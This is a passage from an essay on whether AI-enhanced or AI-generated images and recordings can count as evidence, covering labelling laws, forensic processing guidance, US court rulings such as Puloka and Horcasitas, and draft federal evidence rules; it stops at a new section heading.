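California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, relies much less on meaning. Companies with widely used generative systems must embed hidden information about origin in the images, video and audio those systems create, and must offer users a visible label for content the systems create or alter. The statute has no list of harmless edits like the Commission's. A 2025 amendment requires large online platforms to tell users about such embedded information, and it refers to content that a generative system has generated or "substantially altered". That phrase is close to the European one but doesn't mention semantics.

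India's amended information technology rules of February 2026 are closer to *Masson*. They cover artificially created or altered audio and visual content that appears real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take as genuine. They exclude routine or good-faith editing, such as noise reduction, colour adjustment and compression, unless it materially alters the substance, context or meaning of the original. The word "context" is useful because cropping the cyclist out of the frame changes the context of the hatchback's departure, even though the hatchback looks the same. "Good faith" is harder to apply to recordings because it depends on the editor's motives, which a later viewer usually can't discover.

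### Minor edits and particular questions

A test based on meaning can allow a large share of a picture to be invented. Suppose the resident's video is upright, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, and a broadcaster uses AI to extend it to a widescreen frame of the same height. The new frame is about 3,413 pixels wide, so the software has invented roughly 68 per cent of it. The Commission lists this kind of filling as minor and sets no limit on the amount, though the edit must not be substantive. Most viewers would understand both versions as a video of a car leaving a cyclist in the road. But an insurer could not use the wide version to find out whether another car was parked further along the kerb, because the software invented the empty kerb shown there.

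Details that seem trivial can also decide a particular case. The passer-by whom the Commission gives as an example of an insignificant detail might be the only independent witness, or might need the video to prove where they were that evening. The July list also includes minor changes to playback speed. If someone slows the street video by 5 per cent, hardly anybody will notice, but a hatchback doing 52 kilometres an hour will seem to be doing 49.4, within a limit of 50.

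The Commission insists on judging each case and exempts only edits that leave the meaning alone, so these edits could fairly be read as more than minor. But somebody has to make that judgement at the right time. In *Masson* the Supreme Court made it more than seven years after the article appeared, with the tapes available and the disputed passages identified. A phone's software has to mark a picture or leave it unmarked at the moment of editing, before anyone knows that the kerb, the passer-by or the car's speed will matter.

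Software may be unable to determine what the original meant. When the phone in Masud and colleagues' example redrew an R on a licence plate as an A, the edit was very like sharpening for clarity, which is on the minor list, yet it changed the meaning of the plate. If software turns a smear that might be an 8 or a B into a clear 8, I would also count that as a change of meaning, even when the 8 is correct, because the edited video no longer shows that the character was uncertain. The Court likewise refused to let Malcolm resolve an ambiguity inside quotation marks. If that is right, any enhancement that makes an unreadable plate readable by guessing needs a mark, and the provider's software has to detect when it is guessing.

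A mark is a serious warning if it appears only on pictures whose meaning AI has changed. A provider that marks every picture its software touches, to be safe, weakens that warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has processed 600 published photos and changed the meaning of 10. If the provider marks all 600 instead of only those 10, just one marked photo in 60 has a changed meaning, and people will soon stop paying attention to the marks.

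Defenders of these laws can point out that their purpose is to warn the public about synthetic content, not to certify evidence. Regulators can tolerate an invented kerb if the alternative is a warning on every holiday photo. For evidence, the obvious fix is to ask whether the edit changes the answer to the question in dispute. That would deal with the passer-by and the car's speed. But assessing the edit would then require finding out whether the relevant detail came from the scene, which a test of meaning was supposed to make unnecessary.

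An unmarked file is poor evidence that a picture is unedited. The provider may have considered the edit minor, an older system may have made it before December 2026, or the police may have used a tool exempt by law. A social media platform may also have removed the mark. AI Central reported in March 2026 that most platforms still stripped embedded metadata from uploaded files.

A mark that survives shows only that AI generated or manipulated something in the file. It would be the same whether the software had replaced a cloudy sky or the figure's face. The Commission says providers may record the full history of a file's origin and changes but don't have to. Anyone trying to find out whether the camera recorded the empty hand or a model generated it will need that history, or the original file and a way to repeat the edit.

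## The view that every change must be repeatable and documented: forensic practice

Forensic examiners start with the original file and a full history of every change made to it, neither of which a mark can supply. They may change a recording a great deal, as long as the original survives and another examiner can repeat the steps and get the same result. On this view, an edited recording becomes a fabrication when somebody presents it as the original, or when nobody can retrace the edits.

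### A copy, a log and a second examiner

Two American bodies, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) and the standards organisation ASTM International, publish guidance on forensic image processing. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* (February 2016), still listed as current in August 2026, allow any change an examiner makes through image processing, on four conditions. The examiner must keep the original and work on a copy, document the steps so that a comparably trained person could extract comparable information, present the result as a processed image, and follow the document's other recommendations. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* (E2825-21, 2021) sets almost the same conditions.

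With the street video, an examiner would first calculate a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. Changing one pixel changes the code, so matching codes show that the working copy is identical to the file the resident handed over. Version 1.1 of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis* recommends this check and asks analysts to record the order and settings of every process. (SWGDE issued version 2.0 in December 2025.)

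The order of edits matters even when they are simple. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 on a scale that ends at 255. If the examiner adds 100 and then halves the result, the pixel ends at about 128, because the sum is capped at 255. If the examiner halves it first and then adds 100, it ends at 200. A log that said only "brightness and contrast adjusted" would describe both results.

SWGDE also warns that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand both the original and the processed image. The hatchback driver's lawyer could then hire someone to repeat the work and challenge any step, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether the brightened figure is really what the camera recorded.

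### Doubling two pixels

Resizing shows why examiners trust a fixed rule. Suppose a row in the street video has two pixels with values of 10 and 50, and an examiner wants to widen it to four pixels. Version 1.1 of SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) describes the two simplest methods.

| Method | New row | Source of the new values |
|---|---|---|
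| Nearest neighbour | 10, 10, 50, 50 | Copies of the recorded values |
| Bilinear | 10, 20, 40, 50 | Weighted averages of the recorded values |

Bilinear interpolation averages four recorded pixels, but in a single row only two of them affect the result. The new pixels are half as wide as the old ones, so the centre of the second new pixel lies a quarter of the way from the first old centre to the second. Its value is therefore ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 50 = 20. The third is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 50 = 40. The centres of the outer two new pixels lie beyond the old centres, where software commonly repeats the edge value.

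The weights depend only on the positions of the pixels, not on what the picture shows. If the camera had recorded 10 and 90, the row would have become 10, 30, 70, 90, which anyone can check by hand. SWGDE says the enlarged picture "will not contain data that was not derived from the originals".

Even here the log has to be precise, because different programs use the name "bilinear" for methods that give different results. Some programs place the outer new pixels exactly on the old ones and space the others evenly between them, which gives 10, 23, 37, 50 after rounding.

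A fixed rule can also mislead. Bicubic interpolation uses sixteen neighbours and gives some of them negative weights. Doubling the row 10, 10, 10, 50 with a common version produces a value of about 7 just before the bright edge, darker than any of the recorded values. An examiner can trace the 7 to those values, but a viewer may take it for a thin dark line in the scene. For small objects such as a weapon in a hand, SWGDE suggests nearest-neighbour interpolation, partly because its visible blocks make people less likely to overestimate the detail in the original. That advice would suit the smudge at the figure's visible hand.

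The values a learned upscaler produces depend on both the recorded pixels and the model's weights, the millions of numbers set during training. Given pixel values of 10 and 50, a model trained on number plates might return 10, 10, 50, 50, because printed characters have hard edges, while one trained on misty landscapes might return 10, 22, 38, 50. The results would differ only because the developers chose different training pictures. An examiner with the exact model could reproduce the 22 but couldn't explain it from the street video alone. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that a prosecution expert raised much the same objection to AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*.

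### What the guidance says about AI tools

SWGDE covers machine-learning interpolation in one short paragraph, which urges caution because examiners may find it hard to identify the processes the software applied and replicate them accurately. An upscaler that ran identically every time and showed all its settings would largely meet that concern, but any number plate it reconstructed would still be a guess.

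An earlier overview, SWGDE's *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis* from January 2021, takes no position for or against using AI to process evidence. In August 2026 SWGDE's *Positions and Considerations* listed four statements, on preserving data, face recognition, teleworking and hash codes, and none on AI image tools. But the paragraph on resizing now has more authority than it had in 2022, because the document containing it joined a registry of endorsed forensic standards on 4 August 2026. The listing appears on the web page of the *Video/Imaging Technology & Analysis Subcommittee* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

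*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), a reference document on NIST's website, addresses invented detail more directly, though only in pictures of faces. It warns that results vary with the training data and may include convincing detail that the person's face doesn't have, and it calls for "extreme caution". If investigators use such a tool before searching a face database, they must judge any possible match against the unedited picture, not the AI version.

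The nearest thing to a recent European position is INTERPOL's *False Facades*, a 2026 guideline for police whose main contributors work in Britain and Ireland. INTERPOL says the guideline doesn't necessarily reflect its own views. The guideline describes a "major debate" among audio and video examiners about whether AI tools should have any part in evidence, and leaves the decision to each country. The contributors are readier to accept AI for finding leads, with people checking the results. Before a laboratory relies on an AI tool in forensic work, they want the laboratory to be able to explain which features produced the result, to have a manual way of checking them, and to employ people qualified to do the checking.

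SWGDE's rules for video similarly aren't meant to cover processing that only serves an investigation, such as making a wanted poster. Police could therefore use an AI-sharpened plate to decide which hatchback to look at first without meeting the standards for evidence. They would then need something else to connect that car to the street, because a plate they found by following the software's guess can't confirm that guess.

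### Finding out whether somebody altered a file

Enhancement makes a recording clearer, and the examiner knows every change because they made it. Authentication instead starts with a file whose history is uncertain. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* (2024) describes authentication as checking whether a video's content, context and structure agree with the information provided about it.

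Version 2.0 of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (March 2025) warns against confusing authentication with proof that nobody has changed the file since the police received it. Matching hashes can show that the court's copy is identical to the file on the phone, but they can't show that the image is accurate. If the phone itself had turned an R on a license plate into an A, the hashes would still match, and every copy would contain the wrong letter.

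Not every change matters in authentication either. In a November 2024 draft of its *Guidelines for Forensic Image Analysis*, SWGDE tells examiners to concentrate on changes that affect an image's meaning or content, such as bruises added to a face. European lawmakers chose a similar test to decide which AI edits need a mark.

An examiner who authenticates a picture looks at the file and at the scene it shows. The file's metadata may list the camera, the time and the software that last saved the file. A date later than the supposed recording, or a file layout that the phone in question never produces, is a reason to look further. But metadata can be missing or forged.

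The pixels may also carry a trace of the camera. The detectors on a sensor respond to light slightly differently from one another, so each sensor leaves a faint fixed pattern in its pictures, called photo-response non-uniformity. If an examiner has the resident's phone, comparing its pattern with the video can help show whether that phone recorded it. Compression can also reveal editing. Most formats process a picture in small square blocks, and a pasted patch may break the regular grid or show signs of different compression from its surroundings. Video also stores complete frames in a regular pattern among frames that record mostly changes, and editing can disturb that pattern.

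Examiners check whether the shadows in a scene agree with the light source, whether reflections fit, and whether edges flicker from one frame to the next. In audio, they can check the hum of mains electricity, which a recorder may pick up. The hum's frequency is about 50 or 60 cycles a second and drifts slightly, so a sudden jump in the drift suggests a cut. A real pause contains some hiss or room noise, so perfect digital silence suggests that software inserted it. For these audio methods, INTERPOL draws on a 2022 manual from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes.

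### How AI editing affects the traces

If somebody uses an AI tool to draw the empty hand and pastes only that patch into the original frame, the rest of the frame keeps the noise pattern of the phone's sensor and the patch doesn't. An examiner can then look for an area that differs from its surroundings. This works best when the patch is large, because the noise pattern is far fainter than the picture and examiners need many pixels to measure it. A redrawn character of 60 pixels would probably be too small.

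If an editor regenerates the whole frame, there may be no odd patch to find. The sensor noise disappears everywhere, as Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos pointed out, and the cyclist and the invented hand have been through the same decoder. An examiner may be able to tell from the missing noise that the file didn't come straight from the phone, but not which part of the picture is false. An instruction to brighten the frame would leave the same trace as an instruction to empty the figure's hand. With the original file, the examiner could compare the two frames.

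Published detection research often deals with AI-generated deepfakes rather than manipulation of existing media. This is the scope of the *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, in which Van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 400 studies. A detector's success with fully generated faces is weak evidence that it can find one false character in a real street scene.

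INTERPOL's contributors regard current deepfake detectors as too inconsistent and opaque for forensic conclusions. Human judgement isn't dependable either. The contributors cite a 2025 experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated about 60 per cent of the time.

Even a fairly good detector can leave much doubt about a single file. In an invented example, a police force receives 1,000 recordings, of which 20 contain an AI edit. The detector flags 18 of those 20, and also 49 (5 per cent) of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 flagged files, or 27 per cent, contain an edit. A flag is still 18 times as likely on an edited file as on an unedited one (a likelihood ratio of 0.90 divided by 0.05), so it is a good reason to examine the file, but not enough to accuse anyone of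 forgery.

SWGDE acknowledges that a trained examiner may miss some manipulations in a single image, and recommends examining a series of pictures or a video where possible. It also suggests asking whether anybody had the access, skill, time and software to make the suspected change. Asking about access is still useful, but now that ordinary phones have AI editors, lack of skill or time rules out far fewer people than it used to.

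### Repeatable inventions and accurate random methods

Suppose an examiner finds no sign of tampering in the resident's file, then uses a generative tool in the laboratory to produce the crisp plate and second arm, keeping a complete log. Generative tools usually start from random numbers, and a setting called the seed fixes those numbers. With the same seed, model, instruction and hardware, a second examiner should get the same arm with the same empty hand. The steps would be repeatable and documented, but the hand would still be made up.

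Randomness doesn't make a method inaccurate either. An examiner could estimate the average brightness of a high-definition frame by sampling 10,000 of its two million pixels at random. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 40, the estimate will usually be within one brightness level of the true average. Two examiners would get slightly different numbers, but both would be close enough for almost any purpose.

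Fixing the seed can hide a useful warning. Suppose an upscaler processes the smeared character 20 times with different seeds and draws a B 11 times and an 8 nine times. The disagreement shows that the result is a guess. With one fixed seed, the upscaler draws the same B every time, and every laboratory that checks the work will get the same result. Even 20 Bs from 20 different seeds wouldn't prove that the character was a B, because a model that strongly favours Bs would draw them from a smear that fits either character.

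An honest edit can also break the rule. If a police officer brightens a frame and forgets to write down the setting, nobody can repeat the step exactly. That is poor practice and gives the other side a fair reason to object. But the missing note doesn't make the picture a fabrication, because the brightened figure still comes from the recording.

Examiners can answer that they have never treated repeatability as enough. ASTM also tells them to avoid artifacts that add misleading information to an image. SWGDE says the same, and adds that processing can't replace information that has been totally lost, including anything hidden behind another object. This rules out restoring the arm behind the van, however good the log is. SWGDE also asks whether software is "repeatable and reliable", and whether a method for removing blur accurately models the cause of the blur. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific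 Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations*, from November 2025, advises examiners to be ready for questions about whether anyone has tested their technique and what its error rate is.

This is a good reply, and it shows what repeatability is for. The log records the software and settings, so a second examiner can run them on known plates filmed from the upstairs window at dusk and report the likelihood ratio alongside the sharp plate. Without the log, nobody would know whether the test used the same process as the case.

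The rule against misleading artifacts is harder to apply without such a test. Examiners can often recognise a halo or a twisted face as an error, but a well-formed B looks just as convincing when it is wrong. Testing also takes time, and some tools change before it can be done. If the maker of an online editor replaces its model between the police enhancement and the trial, neither side will be able to run the test, even if the log names every step correctly.

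## What courts ask of enhanced and altered recordings

Trial judges have to decide whether the jury may see a recording, but they rarely have to say whether it is a fabrication. American judges decide admissibility with several older tests, most of which courts developed for documents, weapons and scientific opinions.

### The existing tests

Suppose prosecutors charge the hatchback's driver in a US federal court and want to play the street video. They must first *authenticate* it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard. The judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could find the video genuine. A judge who privately puts the chance that it's genuine at 40 per cent should still admit the video if a reasonable jury could put that chance above 50. Many states have similar rules, and Hruska (2026) notes in the *Drake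 Law Review* that the burden under Iowa's version isn't high.

There are two common ways to authenticate a recording. The resident can testify that the video fairly shows what happened, and the video illustrates the resident's own account. If nobody saw the event, a witness can show that the camera worked properly and that nobody has tampered with the file. Lawyers call this the silent witness theory, because the recording counts as evidence in its own right. Neither way works for the arm that AI drew behind the van, because the resident never saw the real arm and the camera didn't record it.

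A party who wants to prove what a recording shows normally needs the original, but Rule 1003 accepts a duplicate unless somebody raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. Courts can be lenient about duplicates. *A video of a video could be used as evidence* (Laird, 2025) describes *State v. Manning*, in which a shop had given the wrong time stamp for its surveillance video and the Iowa Supreme Court accepted a police officer's body camera footage of that video. But the federal definition of a duplicate requires a process that accurately reproduces the original. An upscaled image of a number plate is meant to differ from the original, so a party has to offer it as something other than a duplicate.

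Courts require proof that a physical object is in substantially the same condition as when the crime happened. In *Gallego v. United States* (1960), a federal appeals court told judges to consider the nature of the object, how it had been kept, and how likely tampering was. Another federal appeals court was stricter about sound recordings in *United States v. McMillan* (1974). Its list of requirements included proof that nobody had changed, added or deleted anything. Read literally, that requirement would exclude a brightened copy of the street video. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) refused to apply the *McMillan* list to altered files and instead considered whether the recording was accurate and trustworthy.

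A further test applies when a party relies on an expert's method. *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector, requires the method to be generally accepted in its field, and some states still use that test. The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Federal judges now consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether it is generally accepted. A new upscaler with a low, published error rate might pass *Daubert* but fail *Frye* because few examiners have heard of it. Under Rule 403, judges can exclude even a reliable exhibit if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

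### *State v. Swinton*

The Connecticut Supreme Court applied such tests to computer-processed pictures in *State v. Swinton* (2004). A jury had convicted Alfred Swinton of a 1991 murder, based partly on bite marks on the victim's body. The state had used two kinds of processed image.

At Swinton's trial, a forensic scientist presented a photograph of a bite mark that had been enhanced with Lucis, a program that reveals some of the differences in grey that are too fine for the eye to see. The scientist explained how the program worked and testified that it had added nothing to the photograph. A dental expert also showed the jury an outline of Swinton's teeth laid over the bite mark with Adobe Photoshop. Somebody else had operated the software, and the expert couldn't explain how it had produced the overlays or how accurate they were.

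The court discussed the difference between using a computer to present evidence and using one to create it, but it did not make the outcome depend on that distinction and treated both the Lucis images and the Photoshop overlays as computer-generated. It required the state to show that the equipment was standard and working, that the software was reliable, that qualified people had followed proper procedures and operated the system correctly, and that the exhibit was the output in question. The Lucis images met these requirements. The Photoshop overlays did not, but the court found the error of admitting them harmless and upheld the conviction.

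Swinton's conviction was wrong. New DNA tests, including tests on samples from the bite marks, excluded him, the dental expert withdrew the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2018. The Lucis enhancement may have been faithful to the photograph, but the expert was wrong to believe that a bite mark in skin could identify a particular person. The court's requirements for the software were not designed to check that belief.

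### *State v. Puloka*

Twenty years after *Swinton*, a trial judge in Washington state had to consider a video enhanced with software that did add detail. *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the case. The state had charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder after a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a phone, and the original ten-second video was already in evidence.

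Puloka's lawyers also wanted the jury to see an enhanced version. Their expert said the original had low resolution, heavy motion blur and blocky edges. The expert had used an AI tool from Topaz Labs to raise the resolution, sharpen the image and smooth its edges, then processed the result in an Adobe program.

The state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the new version had sixteen times as many pixels as the old one. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because any enlargement to four times the width and height increases the pixel count by the same amount, including the simple averaging that examiners use routinely. The analyst's stronger points were that the tool had added information that wasn't in the original file, removed artifacts, and changed shapes and colours, and that no forensic video expert had reviewed its method. The analyst also cited SWGDE's warnings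 about AI enhancement.

Washington follows *Frye*, so the defence had to show that the relevant scientific community accepted the new technique it was offering. In March 2024 the judge decided that this community was forensic video analysts, and that they had not peer-reviewed the Topaz tools, did not generally accept them and couldn't reproduce their results. A judge who had chosen video editors instead might have found general acceptance, because AI upscalers are popular with people who restore old films.

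The defence could cite no appeal ruling, article or other legal source supporting such evidence. Its expert didn't know what videos the developers had trained the model on, or whether the tool used generative AI, and agreed that the algorithms were "opaque and proprietary". The judge also excluded the video under the state's rules on reliability and unfair prejudice. In the judge's view, the model had used opaque methods to determine what viewers should see, and the video did not faithfully show what had happened. Arguments about those methods might also have taken up much of the trial.

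I think the judge reached the right result on the evidence the defence offered, though the missing error rate was a better reason for it than the lack of reproducibility. Nobody seems to have run the tool on clear footage blurred to match the phone video and counted its mistakes. Such a test might matter little under *Frye* but a lot under *Daubert*. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Better-known decisions since then have dealt with a wholly generated video and a claim that a recording might be fake, not with enhancement.

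### *State v. Horcasitas*

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke to the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", then forgave Horcasitas in words Wales had written.

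Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI," and added that the forgiveness felt genuine. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas's lawyers hadn't objected at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, a difficult standard to meet. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, Pelkey, and believed he would have said what it had him say. The words were also consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which another brother read in court. Both the state and the family pointed out that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

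The judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona case, *State v. Rose*. Those photographs had come close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real moment. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes the ruling as saying that the AI video "does not reflect actual events". The court said that the video removed the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice. Because the AI figure had also called the video a true representation of Pelkey, the court concluded that "No disclaimer could cure that error." The court did not object to real footage of Pelkey that the family had included in the same video.

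It is hard to say what effect the video had. Its message was forgiveness, yet the judge gave a longer sentence than the prosecutors wanted. The appeals court acknowledged that the record didn't show precisely how the video affected the decision, but it had no doubt that the video played a part. Wales told Gault that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks in the opinion refer to it several times.

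Wales plans to read the same words herself at the new hearing. The court's objection was therefore to presenting them as her brother's, and listeners who hear them from her will know the opinion is hers. The ruling is a limited precedent for trials because no jury saw the video and the rules of evidence apply more loosely at sentencing.

### *State v. Amyda*

Nine days later the Iowa Supreme Court considered a video that nobody had shown to be false. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the abuser's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police never found the device that made the video and couldn't establish the file's history.

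Amyda argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. His lawyer also cited well-known deepfakes to argue that a copy shouldn't be enough when AI can produce convincing fakes. The court rejected both arguments and upheld the conviction, unanimously according to the legal blog network LexBlog. The woman's detailed identification was enough to authenticate the video. Iowa's rule on duplicates, like the federal one, generally allows a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, and broad worries about AI didn't raise one about this video.

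The details the woman recognised are strong evidence that the video did not show other people in another room. They are weaker evidence against a fake, because somebody with pictures of the room and the tattoo could have used them to generate the video. But Amyda's lawyer offered no evidence that anybody had done so. If raising the possibility were enough, a defendant could get almost any recording excluded. In this case the victim had been asleep, so little else could show what had happened.

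### A draft rule for deepfakes

A federal committee chaired by Judge Jesse Furman has been considering since 2023 whether the low standard for authentication is still adequate. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), published in May, contains the current proposals. The working draft of a new Rule 901(c) covers claims that an item has been "fabricated, in whole or in part, by generative artificial intelligence". A separate draft, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly offers as AI output.

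| Rule | Who must show something | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), in force | The party offering the item | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft 901(c), step one | The party calling it an AI fabrication | Enough for a reasonable person to find fabrication |
| Draft 901(c), step two | The party offering the item | That it is more likely than not authentic, in the judge's own view |
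| Draft 707 | The party offering AI output without an expert witness | That the output is helpful and rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied |

The main change in draft Rule 901(c) is its second step, which sets a higher standard for admitting an item. At present, a witness who recognises the people in a video can get it to the jury even if the other side has good reason to call it a deepfake. The draft's explanatory note says such testimony will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake can fool people who know the scene. If the judge admits the item, the other side can still argue to the jury that it is false.

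The minutes attached to Furman's report mention two cases that the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, thinks would have been decided differently. A New York appeals court excluded a video as an inadequately authenticated deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was requiring parties to prove that every recording is not a fake. In Virginia, a federal court let a witness's testimony authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. *Amyda* would presumably have been decided the same way, because the defence never offered anything that would meet the first step.

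The committee disagreed about how hard that first step would be. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anybody could show that an item was a deepfake if deepfakes are undetectable. Furman thought it might be fairly easy, since a defendant could swear that the person in the video was somebody else. Capra has since suggested signs that could support a challenge. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists them, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody, a missing original file, and evidence that the party offering the item is known to use generative AI tools. Brinsa observes that most of them concern the file's history rather than anything visible in the picture.

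A detection program's result might not be enough for this step on its own, because most of the files it flags may contain no AI edit, as in the earlier police force example.

### Whether an honest enhancement counts as fabricated

The draft defines generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. An AI upscaler seems to fit, since it imitates the pictures it learned from and outputs new pixels. The draft's phrase "in whole or in part" seems to cover one redrawn character on a number plate. Read literally, the draft might count an honest enhancement as partly fabricated.

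The explanatory note applies more narrowly, to an "inauthentic item" that somebody passes off as real. Capra took the same approach when Shapiro asked about prosecutions over AI-generated images of child abuse, saying the rule wouldn't apply when the government admits that the images are fabricated, because nobody is offering them as something they are not. By that reasoning, the rule also wouldn't apply to an examiner who presents a sharpened plate as an AI-enhanced version of the street video. The draft rule would therefore have done little for the prosecutors in *Puloka*, where everyone knew that the defence had used AI.

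Photos from phones that use AI zoom are harder to assess. In Masud and colleagues' example, a phone changed an R on a licence plate to an A. Its owner could honestly have told a court that this was the photo the phone took. If the other side found a second photo showing an R, it would have evidence that generative AI had made part of the first, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. The judge would then have to decide whether the photo was "more likely than not authentic", when the car is authentic and the letter is not. The draft treats the item as a whole and gives no guidance on judging its parts separately. A judge could still admit the photo with the plate covered, or tell the jury not to rely on the lettering.

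In May, one committee member pointed out that generative AI can also turn genuine content into something else. Capra replied that the definition was a starting point, borrowed from a 2023 executive order, and that public comments might improve it. If the committee wants to exclude honest enhancement, it could define an item as fabricated when AI content makes it something other than what the party offering it claims. That wording would cover the unlabelled enhancement and the misread plate but not the labelled enhancement.

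### What Rule 707 would add

Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, already applies when an expert relies on AI, but it leaves a gap when no expert testifies. For example, an officer might use software to sharpen an image of a license plate and give the jury the printout without knowing how the software works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to the printout if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert opinion. An examiner who says the plate's last character is an 8 is giving that kind of opinion, so the output of software that turns a smear into an 8 should probably count too.

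The first published version referred to "machine-generated" evidence, a term most commenters thought too broad. The revised version refers to artificial intelligence instead. It requires advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

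Under the explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. For the street video, the tests on known plates described earlier would provide the validation. Even if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the party offering that result could still succeed by showing how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low.

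The committee thought the hearsay rule would probably not help with AI output, because it protects the right to cross-examine a speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, takes a different view in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin thinks the existing rules can mostly handle forgeries and experts who use AI.

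### Where the drafts stand

Neither Rule 707 nor the deepfake rule is in force. Of 59 written comments on Rule 707, three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised version yet and postponed the deepfake rule. Several members saw no urgent need. In a survey, 15 of 931 federal judges, or 1.6 per cent, said they had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

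The survey can't count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. It isn't known whether the informant used AI. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey answer.

The committee heard from technical experts at a symposium in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she didn't expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future, and that watermarks would improve without becoming completely reliable. These limits make the first step of Rule 901(c) harder to meet, though they may also support the case for a new rule. After the symposium, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing"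 the project. Furman had said in May that even a rule published in the summer of 2026 couldn't take effect before December 2028, so any federal change would now come later than that.

### The views behind the rulings

None of these courts named a theory of photographs, but their reasons fit some of the earlier views better than others. *Swinton* mainly applies the forensic examiners' view. The Photoshop overlays failed because no witness could explain the steps used to make them, regardless of what the overlays showed. But the testimony that Lucis had added nothing to the photograph relies on the idea of dependence on the scene.

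*Puloka* has the same mixture. The *Frye* ruling rests on peer review and reproducibility, which are examiners' concerns. But the complaint that the video showed the model's prediction of what viewers should see would be just as strong if every examiner used the tool. The judge didn't have to consider whether jurors would have made more or fewer mistakes with the upscaled video than with the original, which is the question that matters on the information view.

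The reasoning in *Horcasitas* comes closest to Walton's. The appeals court objected that the video came from the imagination of the victim's sister, and Walton's condition about beliefs would exclude it for the same reason. The court also worried that the video seemed to deserve more weight than it did, since the judge had treated a script written by the sister as evidence of her brother's forgiveness.

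*Amyda* starts from trust, much as Cavedon-Taylor does, and requires a specific reason to withdraw it. It also shows that a recording can depend on testimony and still serve as a check on it. The woman identified a room, her clothes and a tattoo, all of which she knew from waking life, and the video then showed what she could not have seen.

The first step of Rule 901(c) would write that starting point into federal law. Rule 707 is closer to the information view, because a party could satisfy it by measuring how often the software is wrong. Transparency law's test of whether an edit changes the meaning has no exact counterpart here. The closest is the Iowa Court of Appeals' approach to altered files, which can allow a change as long as the recording remains accurate and trustworthy.

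## Can detail supplied by an AI model be evidence?

The ruling in *Puloka* did not settle how accurate detail supplied by an AI model is. If software drew a mouth over a mask, the dependence view would reject the mouth as evidence however good the guess was, while the information view would weigh it by the software's error rate. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured this accuracy, and some of their results seem to conflict.

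### Faces behind masks

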